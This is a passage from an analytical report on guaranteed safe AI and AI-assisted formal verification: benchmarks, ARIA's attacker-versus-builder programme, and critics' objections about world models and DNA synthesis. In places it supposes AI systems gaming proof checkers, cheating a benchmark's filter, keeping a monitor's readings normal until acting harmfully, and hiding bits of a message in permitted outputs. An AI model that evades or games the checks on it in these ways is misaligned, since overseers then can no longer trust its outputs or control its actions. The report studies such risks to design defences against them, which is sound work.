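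ARIA restricts this claim to what it calls "pure cyber", which excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit a badly configured system, tamper with a supplier's software or take physical measurements of a device. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. On that estimate, most of the cost comes from attacks that a proof about code cannot prevent. Many of those attacks involve people, whose behaviour is the hardest thing to put in a world model.

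Advances in AI also made the work more urgent. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Firefox's developer rated 14 of them highly severe. Ammann argues in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that better bug-finding helps attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders have to get each fix installed on old systems that cannot easily stop running. Each fix closes only one vulnerability, while a proof can rule out a whole class of them. ARIA points out in its revised thesis that AI agents now write software much faster than anyone can check it.

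### What proofs cost before AI

The best-known verified programs took years of expert work. Experts spent roughly 27 person-years on the seL4 microkernel, which has only 9,300 lines of code. A million-line program would take about 2,900 person-years at the same rate, and probably more, since effort has tended to grow faster than program size. CompCert, a compiler that translates the programming language C into machine code, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. Other projects can use CompCert to reduce the risk that a faulty compiler will turn a correct program into a vulnerable one.

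DARPA's HACMS programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017, moved formal methods from the laboratory to the control software of real vehicles. The manned helicopter resisted expert attackers, which is good evidence that proofs about code can hold up on real equipment. The attackers were testing the software's security, though, and a helicopter with secure software can still crash. HACMS also left the cost problem unsolved, and Ammann admits that formal methods are still a tool for specialists.

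### The vericoding benchmark

If AI could find the proofs, most of that cost would disappear. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how close AI was to doing this. Vericoding is the team's term for having an AI write both a program and a proof that it meets a formal specification. They contrast it with "vibe coding", in which the AI writes a program from a plain English description, without a proof. The team came from the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and included Tegmark and Dougherty, which links the benchmark directly to the people behind guaranteed safe AI.

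One of its tasks is to add two binary numbers. Each number is a list of digits with the smallest first, so [1, 1] stands for 1 + 2 = 3 and [0, 1, 1] stands for 2 + 4 = 6. Given two valid lists, the program must return a list that meets two conditions:

- every digit is 0 or 1
- value of the result = value of the first list + value of the second list

For 3 and 6, the list [1, 0, 0, 1] passes, because 1 + 8 = 9. An obvious program adds the digits column by column and carries, as children learn to do at school. Testing it on every pair of 64-digit lists would take 2¹²⁸ trials, but a short proof covers lists of any length. Let a and b be the first digits, A and B the values of the remaining digits, and c the carry coming in. The total is:

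(a + 2A) + (b + 2B) + c = (a + b + c) + 2(A + B)

The program writes a digit d and carries c′, with a + b + c = d + 2c′. The total is therefore d + 2(A + B + c′), so the result is correct as long as the program correctly adds the remaining digits with the carry c′. Those lists are one digit shorter, and the same argument can be repeated until no digits are left.

The specification allows extra zeros at the end of a list because they do not change its value, so a program that added a thousand of them to every answer would also pass.

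In the experiment, a language model received the definitions and the specification, with gaps where the program and proof should go. A filter looked for known ways of cheating, such as Lean's "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof. The proof checker then ran on the completed file. If anything failed, the model received the error messages and could try again. It had five attempts on most tasks and ten on the hard arithmetic ones. It could also rewrite its program to make the proof easier.

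| Language | Specifications collected | Left after quality checks | Success rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 2,334 | 82% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 2,334 | 2,166 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 6,368 | 27% |

The models had no special training for the task. Adding a plain-English description made no significant difference, which suggests that the proofs were the main obstacle. Models did better when they were given the program and only had to prove it correct in Dafny. Their success rate on that task rose from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year.

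The tasks differed between the three languages. Nearly two-thirds of the Lean tasks came from one collection with no counterpart in the other two languages, and some of those tasks require several functions that work together. Dafny and Verus also pass much of the reasoning to an automatic solver, whereas in Lean the model has to write out more of the proof itself. The highest success rate came in a language whose users have to trust such a solver, which is a far bigger program than the 300-line checker that Tegmark and Omohundro had in mind in 2023.

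Most of the tasks involve a single function, so a high score would not have shown that a model could verify an operating system. Bursuc and colleagues also found flaws in the specifications. In a random sample of those that a language model had translated from one language to another, a handful had trivial solutions, because the translation had dropped a condition or the original had never expressed what its human authors meant.

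### Larger proofs in 2026

Nobody seems to have published a newer score for the whole benchmark, and ARIA was still quoting the 2025 percentages in May 2026. That month a thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), used the benchmark as its main broad test. It also used Dalek Bench, in which a model completes and repairs Lean proofs inside an existing code repository. Models have improved so much at mathematics and programming since September 2025 that current ones would probably score far higher.

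Work on real software is now more informative than the benchmark. In early 2026, the Lean FRO, which develops the Lean language, used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in virtually every computer. The team then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. Like the models in the benchmark, this AI had no special training in proving theorems.

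Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* lists several companies with similar aims. Harmonic used its AI agent Aristotle on a C library for arithmetic with very large numbers. The agent fixed bugs and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. In a proof of equivalence, the old program serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a new one, but the new program must also reproduce any mistakes that remain in the old one. SF-Tensor is formalising the low-level language that NVIDIA's chips use, so that it can prove programs for those chips correct. &Truth plans to prove AI-written software correct, and its key people include Clark Barrett, a co-author of the 2024 position paper.

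Frontier developers work on a larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) covers security proofs for 123 open-source libraries. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports more than three million lines of proof about the cryptography in the messaging app Signal. CompCert needed 100,000 lines, so there is little doubt that finding proofs now takes far less work.

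### Turning what a network has learned into verified code

Verified code would do more for AI safety if it could replace neural networks, as Tegmark and Omohundro hoped in 2023. After the vericoding results, Tegmark returned to the idea in a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*. He proposes that people use their most powerful networks to discover new algorithms and knowledge, have AI rewrite those discoveries as ordinary code with proofs, and deploy only the code. Tegmark says that if Bengio invented a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write the program down and then verify it, rather than put him on board to steer.

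The plan depends on how much of a network's knowledge anyone can write down. Tegmark points out that cats cannot code at all, while people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into programs. He conjectures that this fraction grows with intelligence, so systems close to superintelligence would be very good at turning their knowledge into programs. This comparison is weak evidence for a trend, because it covers only three levels of intelligence and one of them is hypothetical. Tegmark's 96 per cent figure doesn't support the conjecture either, because it comes from the benchmark's easier task of proving existing programs correct.

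An extracted program would have to meet the specification but would not have to match the network exactly. This makes the plan promising for tasks with a clear definition of success, such as sorting data or compressing files. Nobody has such a specification for recognising a face or giving good advice. Tegmark's own example still requires a world model. To prove that a program will bring a rocket safely to the space station, engineers need a mathematical description of the engines, the fuel, the station's movements and everything that might go wrong.

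### ARIA's test against a live opponent

Most of these projects chose their own specifications and judged their own success, but ARIA's cybersecurity projects add an independent team of attackers. The £20 million call offered about £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each of three to six "blue teams" of builders, and £2 million to £3 million to one "red team" of attackers. No organisation may be on both a blue team and the red team. The blue teams must make AI central to their method, because ARIA wants to know whether AI makes proofs practical for production software.

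The work runs in eight-week cycles. Each blue team spends six weeks building a component and proving that it meets a stated specification under a stated threat model. The red team can watch this work, and then has one week to break the result. It must document any successful attack well enough for others to reproduce it. In the last week, the blue team studies the report and agrees a new target with ARIA. Short cycles let ARIA choose harder targets as the models improve, which would be difficult under a conventional three-year grant.

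The main cost of the seL4 proof was experts' time, but ARIA's budget also allows for heavy spending on computing. ARIA expects a typical blue team to have two to four people, who would put in at most five person-years by the end of the programme in November 2027. Each team may spend up to about £200,000 per cycle on computing, which would come to £1.4 million over seven cycles, or around half of the award.

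ARIA suggested targets in four areas: critical infrastructure, widely used software such as browsers and operating systems, the systems that run AI models, and proof checkers themselves. One example involved WireGuard, which encrypts traffic between devices. A blue team would verify the software that decides which devices may connect to which. The proof would have to show that each device can find and reach only the machines it is allowed to use, including after someone replaces a key or withdraws a device's permission. The team could assume that the encryption works and that identities are issued correctly.

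ARIA went on to choose eight projects, so interest or quality must have exceeded its expectations. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA offers the teams its contacts among security specialists and infrastructure operators to help them write realistic specifications and find users. All specifications and proofs must be public, so outsiders will be able to check what each team proved.

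The first projects were due to start on 1 September 2026, which would put the first week of attacks in mid-October. ARIA does not appear to have published any outcomes. The red team was supposed to handle three to five systems at once, so with eight projects each system may get less attention unless ARIA has enlarged the team. A component that survives a week of attacks may be secure, or the attacks may not have been thorough enough. The results would be easier to interpret if the same attackers also spent a week on unverified software that does the same job.

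A successful attack could be more instructive, because its cause would show which part of the method had failed. The specification might have left something out, one of the assumptions might have been false, or the checker might have accepted a bad proof.

### How verified software can still fail

Each of these failures can occur even when AI has made proofs easy to produce. The zlib theorem shows how a specification can be true and still leave out what the software is for. It requires that decompression undo compression, so a program that copied every file without compressing it would satisfy it. The theorem also covers only files that the compressor produced, so a different theorem would have to cover malicious files that an attacker sends to the decompressor.

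Gaps in the threat model are harder to notice. Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake. A verifier can prove that the program accepts the right password and no other. An attacker guessing blindly has 26⁸ possible passwords to try, or about 209 billion. But the program takes slightly longer for each correct letter, so an attacker who can measure the delay can work out the letters one by one, in at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't rule out this attack because its model of the program leaves out time.

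A proof can also rely on a wrong model of the machine. A program searching a sorted list repeatedly looks at the midpoint between two positions, which it may calculate by adding them and dividing by two. This always works with ordinary whole numbers, but many programs store positions as 32-bit numbers, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If the positions are 1.5 billion and 1.6 billion, their sum exceeds this limit and wraps round to a negative number, giving a midpoint of about −597 million. A proof would expose this error only if it modelled 32-bit arithmetic instead of ordinary whole numbers.

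Even for software, somebody has to write part of the world model. ARIA notes that manufacturers usually describe a processor's behaviour only in prose documents hundreds of pages long, and ambiguities in these documents come to light when two chips behave differently. Below this described behaviour are the circuits, which can leak information through effects such as timing. Extending a proof to cover another layer removes some assumptions, but an attacker can still exploit the assumptions about the layers below.

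The proof checker is another possible weak point. An AI system that searches for anything the checker will accept may find a flaw in the checker before it finds a real proof. Bursuc and colleagues saw a mild form of this in the cheating their filter had to catch. Because of this risk, ARIA counts proof checkers among the most valuable things to verify.

Engineers can test a specification by applying it to software with known faults. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier 2026) relays a report that Google DeepMind did this with old versions of Signal, and that the proofs failed where they should have. This is reassuring only about kinds of mistakes that people have made before.

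### What software proofs contribute to the original framework

Success with software strongly supports one of the framework's central claims, that people can safely use an untrusted AI to find proofs as long as they trust the checker. In 2024 the evidence for this was mainly examples from mathematics, but the claim now holds for software in everyday use. It was also the least controversial part of the proposal, so this success should not change anyone's mind much about the parts they doubted.

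AI can help draft specifications, and experts can state the purpose of a compression library or a cryptographic protocol in a few lines. Yet specification errors turned up even in the benchmark's small exercises, and Ammann considers it still hard to write good specifications for real systems and to do so at scale. The problem becomes more pressing as proofs become easier to produce, because a team can now prove many statements before anyone has asked whether they are the right ones.

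These experiments are much less informative about world models. When a proof about software depends on a wrong assumption, engineers can often trace the fault to a line of documentation or a property of a chip and correct the model. Chips of the same design also behave almost identically, so the correction helps everyone who uses them. But no two patients, drivers or electricity markets are the same, and their behaviour can change in response to the system that the model is supposed to check.

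ARIA's project on containing AI agents comes closest to the gatekeeper. Verified isolation could guarantee that an agent can affect the outside world only through a channel that people control. Any gatekeeper needs this guarantee, because its checks are useless if the agent can get around them. But a proof of isolation covers only how a message leaves. If the agent tries to send an engineer plausible but dangerous instructions through the permitted channel, deciding whether to let them through requires a model of what the engineer will do next.

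## Arguments over whether the open world can be modelled and specified

Critics of guaranteed safe AI mostly accept that AI can find proofs, but they doubt that anyone can describe the world, and what counts as harm in it, well enough for a proof to keep people safe. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) compared the proposal with what engineers can prove today about Mars landers and self-driving cars. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, speaking only for himself. He likes formal verification but thinks that many papers overpromise what it can do.

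Ammann answered both critics in early 2025. Omohundro, Martinez Suñé and the researcher David Manheim had already replied in comments under Dickson's essay. The critics are right about general chatbots, and Ammann accepts this. In narrower domains, most of their objections limit what a guarantee covers but don't make it worthless. The objection about the size of neural networks is to something the 2024 position paper does not propose.

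### Proofs concern symbols and not the world

People can prove things only about rules and symbols. A drone is neither, so a proof about a drone is a proof about a description of it. Dickson adds that a proof that drones never crash would be worth a lot of money, so if such proofs were practical, examples would come to mind at once. He knew of none for any physical system.

His main comparison is with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to verify that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. They proved nothing about a short circuit, a defective transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20 per cent of the failure risk to software. If every failure had a single cause, perfect software would therefore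 have lowered the failure rate only this far:

50% × (1 − 0.2) = 40%

The example shows that a proof about code can guarantee little about a mission. It is weaker evidence against guaranteed safe AI, because PropCheck had no model of the landing, and the 2024 paper adds a world model to address that limitation.

A reader of the essay offered a closer comparison, ACAS X, a system that tells aircraft how to avoid each other. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin published a formal verification of it in 2015. That proof concerns the movement of aircraft, so Dickson was wrong that nothing of the kind exists. But it covers only part of the problem, and it assumes that aircraft follow the system's instructions and nothing on board breaks. The verifiers also had to use simulation to study many of the issues they uncovered.

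Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday matter and that engineers' models rest on it. Another reader doubted that this would help, arguing that nobody could work out from quantum field theory alone how water freezes under pressure. Engineers, the reader said, fit most of their approximations to experiments, then overbuild to allow for effects they cannot model. The reader's argument is stronger, because a complete theory does not help a verifier that cannot compute with it.

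Omohundro is on firmer ground when he says that a proof does not have to simulate anything. One of his examples is a weight on a spring. If no energy enters or leaves, the weight's mass m, speed v and distance x from its resting point always satisfy

½mv² + ½kx² = E, and so |x| ≤ √(2E/k)

where k is the stiffness of the spring and E is the total energy. With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and one joule of energy, the weight never moves more than 10 centimetres from its resting point, however long it swings. If outside pushes can add up to three joules, the limit becomes 20 centimetres. The calculation is simple and holds for ever, but somebody still has to justify the three joules.

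Omohundro also pointed to the world's five million bridges, most of which stand because engineers follow tested design rules. An AI could design a bridge and prove in Lean that the design obeys the rules, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the designer. A critic answered that the rules work because engineers want their bridges to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably obey every rule and still succeed. Omohundro conceded that current engineering practice is unlikely to withstand powerful adversaries. This is a serious gap, because the designer in a guaranteed safe system is an untrusted AI. Rules written for honest engineers would need much more work before a proof of compliance was good evidence of safety.

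So the premise is true, but it only limits the framework's scope. Dalrymple and colleagues define every guarantee relative to a world model. Dickson concludes that people may at best get guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. Ammann replies that short periods are often enough, provided a backup controller can take over at the end of each one.

Supporters would also monitor the system for departures from the model. Hatfield-Dodds thought this was an excellent idea, but one that nobody with a real guarantee would need. A real guarantee can still need a monitor, because the guarantee holds only while the model fits the system, and the monitor checks that fit. As with the overflowing tank, a monitor is useful only if the departure shows up before the damage. Grid operators may notice demand drifting out of the expected range in time to act. But nobody can recall a virus after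 its release, and an AI that understands the monitor may keep every reading normal until it takes the harmful action.

### The most serious threats are too complex to model

Even a conditional guarantee requires somebody to write the model. Dickson's hardest case is a chatbot that must not help to spread misinformation. Its answer may end up in a political speech, on social media or in an email to anyone in the world, so the people writing the model do not know whose minds to include. Hatfield-Dodds adds that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. He thinks a world model only shifts the difficulty, because developers must then convince everyone that the model matches the world. He would prefer developers to list the harms they fear and ask directly why each one would or would not happen.

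Choosing how detailed a model should be is itself a problem. Omohundro cited the 2024 collapse of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which was hit by a container ship that had lost power, as an engineering failure that better methods might prevent. A reader asked how anyone could prove that a ship will keep its power. The proof would be impossibly long in a model built from basic physics, but trivial on a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail. Omohundro answered that engineers cannot prevent all physical failures but can limit their probability and the damage they do. That is a reasonable aim, but somebody still has to choose a model that includes the failures that matter.

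Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the complexity objection. They propose including uncertainty about the model in the calculation, so that a doubtful model gives a weaker guarantee. They also argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair answer to someone who prefers testing, but it gives no reason to think that a good enough model exists.

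They argue that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can do that, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But an attacker only needs to understand the world well enough for one plan to work, and can correct that plan along the way, whereas a gatekeeper's model has to include everything that could go wrong with every plan it approves.

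The position paper proposes modelling human behaviour by listing what people might do instead of predicting what they will do. This works well for a driver, whose car can only brake, turn and accelerate so fast, but badly for someone reading a message. If the model allows the reader to do anything at all, some of those actions are harmful, so the gatekeeper blocks every message. If the model leaves out the possibility that a message talks the reader into something dangerous, it is unsound against the kind of AI that people worry about.

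Hatfield-Dodds considers it laughable to claim that sound models of this kind can be informative enough to be useful. Another critic asked Ammann how anyone would write such a model for human psychology, and her essay gives no method. Ammann herself had said that natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety, and that guaranteed safe AI is not a promising way to make chatbots safe. The objection therefore succeeds for open-ended systems.

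Ammann recommends the framework for domains that scientists understand well and where chaotic processes do not dominate. Human behaviour can be part of such a domain if individual differences average out. Suppose each of a million households independently has a 10 per cent chance of boiling a kettle in a given minute. About 100,000 will boil one, and the chance that the number falls outside 98,500 to 101,500 is below one in a million. A grid operator can plan for that without knowing about any particular household. But the calculation fails when a football match ends and everyone gets up at once. An AI system that could message all the households could cause a similar surge, so the model would also have to limit what the system can send.

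The original paper did contain some of the ambition that critics attacked. Its examples include a household robot that makes sure no harm comes to people, and a medical adviser whose world model covers human physiology and disease. The authors warned that some of their examples were a long way off. Ammann's list of suitable uses, such as power grids and supply chains, is much more modest, but critics who had read only the 2024 paper could not have known which uses she would include.

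She does have one way to limit an AI's influence on people without modelling their minds. The gatekeeper can require a proof that an answer is correct and also that it is the only correct answer. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,024 different delivery schedules would all be acceptable, the AI's choice among them can carry about 10 bits:

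log₂ 1,024 = 10

At 10 bits per schedule, 1,000 schedules could hide a 10,000-bit message, or about 1,250 characters. Where requiring a unique answer is too strict, Ammann suggests limiting the freedom to choose among acceptable answers. The method suits calculations, and schedules if a fixed rule breaks ties, but not conversation, because most questions have countless acceptable answers.

### Nobody can measure the starting conditions

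A perfect model of the body would still need data about a particular body. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, and people had to correct its errors by hand. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes. Dickson complains that the position paper deals with this problem only in a footnote.

In that footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even perfect knowledge of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on facts about human cells. They propose to estimate such facts from data and allow cautiously for the remaining uncertainty. Ammann similarly replies that a safety limit may need only a range of values, not the exact data that exact predictions need.

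A safety guarantee can still hold when sensor data is imprecise, but the controller has fewer inputs to choose from. In the water tank example from the start of the report, the level must stay between 0 and 10, and disturbances can change it by up to 1 in either direction. The gatekeeper accepted an input of +1 at a level of 8. If the sensor reads 8 but may be wrong by up to 0.5, the true level is between 7.5 and 8.5. An input of +1 could then raise the level to 10.5, so the gatekeeper rejects it. It accepts an input of +0.5, which keeps the level between 7 and 10.

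When small errors grow quickly, the predicted range becomes too wide to be useful. An error of one millimetre that doubles every day exceeds a kilometre after 20 days. Dalrymple had already excluded domains where errors grow this fast from the British programme. Dickson's objection is decisive against detailed simulations of people, but Dickson largely misreads the proposal, which asks for ranges rather than exact forecasts.

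### Model weights are too large to reason about

Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too big for formal verification tools. Simplifying the arithmetic by treating the model's numbers as real numbers doesn't help, because computers store most of them in floating-point form, which keeps only a limited number of digits, so the proof may not apply to the actual model. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0.

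Ammann and Omohundro largely agree with him, and Tegmark and Omohundro had already written in 2023 that language models appear "far too messy" for easy verification. But as an argument against guaranteed safe AI, the objection misreads the proposal, in which the gatekeeper checks outputs and nobody has to prove anything about the weights.

The misreading is understandable, because the same 2023 paper promises "proof-carrying AGI" and tells anyone who wants an AI that never lies or escapes to run only versions that provably obey those requirements. Both passages refer to AI rewritten as ordinary code, but a reader could easily take them to mean proving things about neural networks.

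The size problem also arises when the AI's output is a neural network, such as a controller for a power station. The verifier then has to check that network, and researchers have so far verified only fairly small ones. Chip designers have a similar problem with circuits. One reader of Dickson's essay cited a 2023 paper in which a proof that a circuit divides numbers correctly took seven and a half hours of computing, even with the problem split into parts. Engineers still test whole chips by simulation.

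Omohundro thought that the tool had relied on brute force, and that AI with access to general mathematics could follow the engineers' reasoning about why a chip works. Another supporter noted that a proof only has to be found once and that computers can work on many proofs in parallel. AI has since improved so quickly at proofs that the supporters' optimism about circuits looks justified. However, a large network trained on human text lacks the precise specifications that circuits have.

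### Nobody can specify harm

A genuine photograph with the wrong caption may do as much damage as a fake one, and Dickson asks whether a specification should count it as misinformation. Another critic imagined a program that must never trigger an undiscovered bug in someone else's server. Each message the program sends might be harmless by itself, and nobody can write a rule that identifies which messages would trigger a bug before the bug is found.

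Dalrymple and colleagues describe much of this problem themselves. A specification could forbid a chatbot to give advice that it "believes" to be harmful, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to read a network's beliefs. The specification could instead use a measurable stand-in for harm, but an AI that plans well may find harmful actions that satisfy the stand-in. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The specification has to become more accurate as the AI becomes stronger.

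Their best reply is that a system can have a clear specification even if its parts do not. For example, engineers can mathematically define a collision even though nobody can define what makes a group of pixels a pedestrian. Ammann likewise wants specifications to list which states a particular system may enter, without covering everything else that people value. A specification for a water tank, for instance, does not need a theory of harm. She adds that AI can help by looking for surprising cases that a draft specification allows, and that outsiders can read and criticise a written specification much more easily than the values a model gets from training.

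Omohundro's approach to undiscovered server bugs is to verify the server instead of the program that contacts it. If the server provably resists every message, nobody has to specify which messages are harmful. This makes a hopeless problem solvable in principle, but the work is still enormous because the approach protects only the servers that somebody has verified.

Martinez Suñé disputed another claim in Dickson's essay, that supporters want failure rates of zero. The position paper also accepts a limit on the probability of harm. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, likewise asks for an AI that is provably unlikely to take a harmful action. Dickson replied that only guarantees very close to 100 per cent are interesting when a single failure could be catastrophic, and invited readers to suggest counterexamples.

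Dickson's arithmetic is correct. A DNA machine with a 1 per cent chance of making a dangerous pathogen on each order would probably make one within 69 orders. But a probabilistic limit can be much lower. At one in a billion per order, the risk over a million orders would be about 0.1 per cent. Martinez Suñé is therefore right about what the paper proposes, though the limit must be extremely low for the worst dangers, as Dickson argues.

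Such a low figure is harder to reach against an attacker than against accidents. The position paper notes that if two safety components fail independently, each at most once in n cases, both fail together at most once in n². Two independent checks that each miss one accident in 1,000 would together miss one in a million. But an attacker will look for a case that both checks miss. The limit must then hold for the worst possible request, and probability can be used only for things the attacker cannot choose, such as equipment failures.

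Together, these replies adequately defend the framework for systems whose permitted states engineers can list in advance, but not for a general-purpose assistant, where specifying harm is as decisive an obstacle as modelling people.

### Nobody can tell whether the proof describes this machine

Dalrymple and colleagues hope that proof certificates will let parties cooperate with very little trust. Dickson asks how a buyer would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Its circuits may contain a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor, and a thorough inspection might mean taking it apart. Users of an internet chatbot cannot even see the machine. He concludes that any such guarantee would need intensive and continuous physical inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

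Ammann and Omohundro would use cryptography to check that the machine is running the code covered by the proof. In a typical scheme, a chip holds a secret key that never leaves it. When the chip loads a program, it calculates a fingerprint of the code and signs the fingerprint with the key. A distant user checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one in the proof. If someone opens the case, sensors erase the key so the chip can no longer sign anything.

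This largely establishes which program is running, as long as the user trusts the chip's manufacturer and the sensors. Attackers can also exploit physical effects without opening the case. Omohundro gives the example of Rowhammer, in which a program reads the same memory cells so often that nearby bits flip. He believes that formal models of the electronics could eventually rule out such attacks, but Ammann accepts that for now people also have to trust the hardware. A signature from a chip also cannot establish that a bridge contains the right steel or that a machine contains the right chemicals.

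This objection leaves a company's guarantee about its own model mostly intact, because a company that puts a gatekeeper around its model knows which machine it is running. A foreign government doesn't know this, yet the position paper presents international agreements as one of the main benefits of proof. It cites nuclear treaties as the precedent, but those also rely on inspectors. Guarantees between rivals are therefore harder to obtain and more dependent on trust than the paper suggests.

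### The dispute over DNA synthesis

The argument about machines that make DNA to order involves all of these disagreements. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that such machines should not operate "without a proof of safety", and that AI systems for biochemical design should produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans". Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a system that would reject sequences useful for making pathogens or toxic chemicals and accept beneficial ones. Its world model would describe how molecular structures cause disease.

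Hatfield-Dodds said that proving DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since scientists do not yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Dickson argued that the only precise way to predict a new virus's effects is to simulate it in a complete human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, made up of two billion atoms. A body has about 36 trillion cells, and a year contains 26,280 periods of 20 minutes:

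36 trillion × 26,280 ≈ 10¹⁸

Simulating one year would therefore take about a billion billion times as much work, even if human cells were as simple as that one and never affected each other.

Manheim replied that Dickson had replaced the proposal with a far harder one and then refuted that. He pointed out that the position paper also mentions synthesisers that provably cannot make "certain pathogens", which requires only a list of forbidden sequences and a reliable way to recognise them. His complaint is fair about that passage, but the paper's longer example does require a model of how molecules cause disease, so Dickson did not invent the harder version.

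Ammann suggested something in between. She argued that a verifier does not need to simulate a body to show that a virus cannot infect people. It can check whether each protein that the virus produces could let it in when paired with each protein on the surface of human cells. Each check would cover a patch of cell membrane with a radius of only 100 nanometres. If a virus had 10 proteins and human cells displayed 3,000, there would be 30,000 pairs, a manageable number. The difficulty is to prove that each pair cannot let the virus in, and to make sure that larger groups of proteins acting together cannot either.

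She accepts that the whole scheme is beyond current abilities and that the test alone would reject too much. Her plan therefore adds a collection of antibodies. Laboratories could make a suspicious sequence if an antibody against it existed, and clinics would produce the antibody if the threat appeared. This would permit more useful work, but the guarantee would again depend on events in the open world, because people would have to detect an outbreak and deliver treatment quickly enough.

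Omohundro's version contains almost no biology. In his comments, he proposed that a government database or an expert committee approve and digitally sign sequences, and that synthesisers refuse any sequence without a valid signature. The proof would cover the signature check and the hardware that protects it.

| What the machine checks | What a proof would guarantee | What it would wrongly block | What it would miss |
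|---|---|---|---|
| Effects in a simulated human body | The sequence does no harm in the body and use that were simulated | Little, if the simulation were exact | People who differ from the simulated body, and other uses of the sequence |
| Entry into human cells | A virus with these proteins cannot enter by any route in the model | Some gene therapies and other useful medicines | Toxins that need no virus, diseases of crops and livestock, and routes outside the model |
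| A list of forbidden pathogens | The machine never makes anything the list covers | Legitimate research on those pathogens, such as vaccine work | New pathogens and anything else the list leaves out |
| A list of approved sequences | The machine makes only what the experts have signed | Nearly all new sequences until somebody approves them | The experts' mistakes, and machines without the check |

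The approved list is the strictest of the practical options. There are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible sequences of 100 DNA letters, so any list excludes almost all of them. Most would be useless, but a biologist who wanted to try something new would have to wait for approval. The list also blocks dangerous sequences that nobody has thought of yet, which a list of forbidden pathogens cannot do.

Engineers could begin work on either list now, since both rely mainly on secure software and tamper-resistant hardware. Dickson's question about whether the machine matches the proof then matters most, because a synthesiser with a disabled signature check offers no protection. The biological judgement has moved from the world model to the committee, much as Hatfield-Dodds predicted, and the experts would have to make it with today's incomplete knowledge.

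## Arguments over usefulness, timing and competition

If engineers could write sound world models for power grids and DNA synthesisers but never for conversation, guaranteed safe AI might work as designed and still do little about the dangers that prompted it. Those dangers come mainly from AI systems that talk to people, write software and choose their own next steps. The approach might also arrive too late, or be outcompeted by unverified AI.

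### Feasible in closed domains, important in open ones

In early 2025, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains and leave out natural language when arguing that the framework is feasible, but say the world needs rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when arguing that it is important. He admitted that the two arguments often come from different people. He had turned down an offer to co-author the 2024 position paper because he disagreed with many of its central claims, though he supports the research as part of a varied portfolio.

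Advocates have made both arguments. Dalrymple and colleagues begin with systems that have "a high degree of autonomy and general intelligence", though they also mention safety-critical uses. Ammann aims the framework at systems powerful enough to help criminals cause large-scale harm, but not powerful enough to discover new physics by computation alone and exploit it. Such systems might manipulate people, copy themselves to other computers or do AI research unaided. Yet she recommends the framework for areas such as power grids and supply chains, and excludes chatbots.

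These positions are compatible if the dangerous system is general but people give it only narrow jobs. An AI that could manipulate anyone who chatted with it has little chance to do so if its only output is a grid schedule that has to pass a verifier. Ammann describes this as containment, which gets useful work out of an AI without trying to change its goals. This approach excludes every job for which nobody can write a specification. One critic asked her what share of economically valuable work would be left, which her essay does not estimate, and suggested that the proposal might otherwise amount to not building such systems.

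Ammann replies that many narrow applications add up. Each covers a single domain, but teams can use the same procedure to produce one after another. She expects the main strategic benefit to come from securing critical infrastructure, so that a rogue person or AI can do less damage.

How much protection the applications provide together depends on the threat. Suppose a country has 100 similar water plants and verifies the controllers in 90 of them. If all the plants were equally prone to the accidents that the proofs rule out, verification would cut the expected number of those accidents by 90 per cent. But an attacker who wants to poison one town can choose one of the ten unverified plants. An attacker who needs to disable most of the plants at once, as an AI trying to seize control of a country probably would, has a much harder task.

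Hatfield-Dodds said that better software security would be great but was "not really an AI safety agenda", and later added that it could be part of one. Other readers replied that a developer with a safe and useful model gains little if a foreign government steals a copy and misuses it. Dougherty, in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025), argues that hardening the power grid more than ordinary threats would justify might make it harder for an escaped model to take over. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. That is a respectable rank for a supporting measure, but Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 subtitle had made the much stronger claim that provable safety was "the only path to controllable AGI".

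### Proof between rivals

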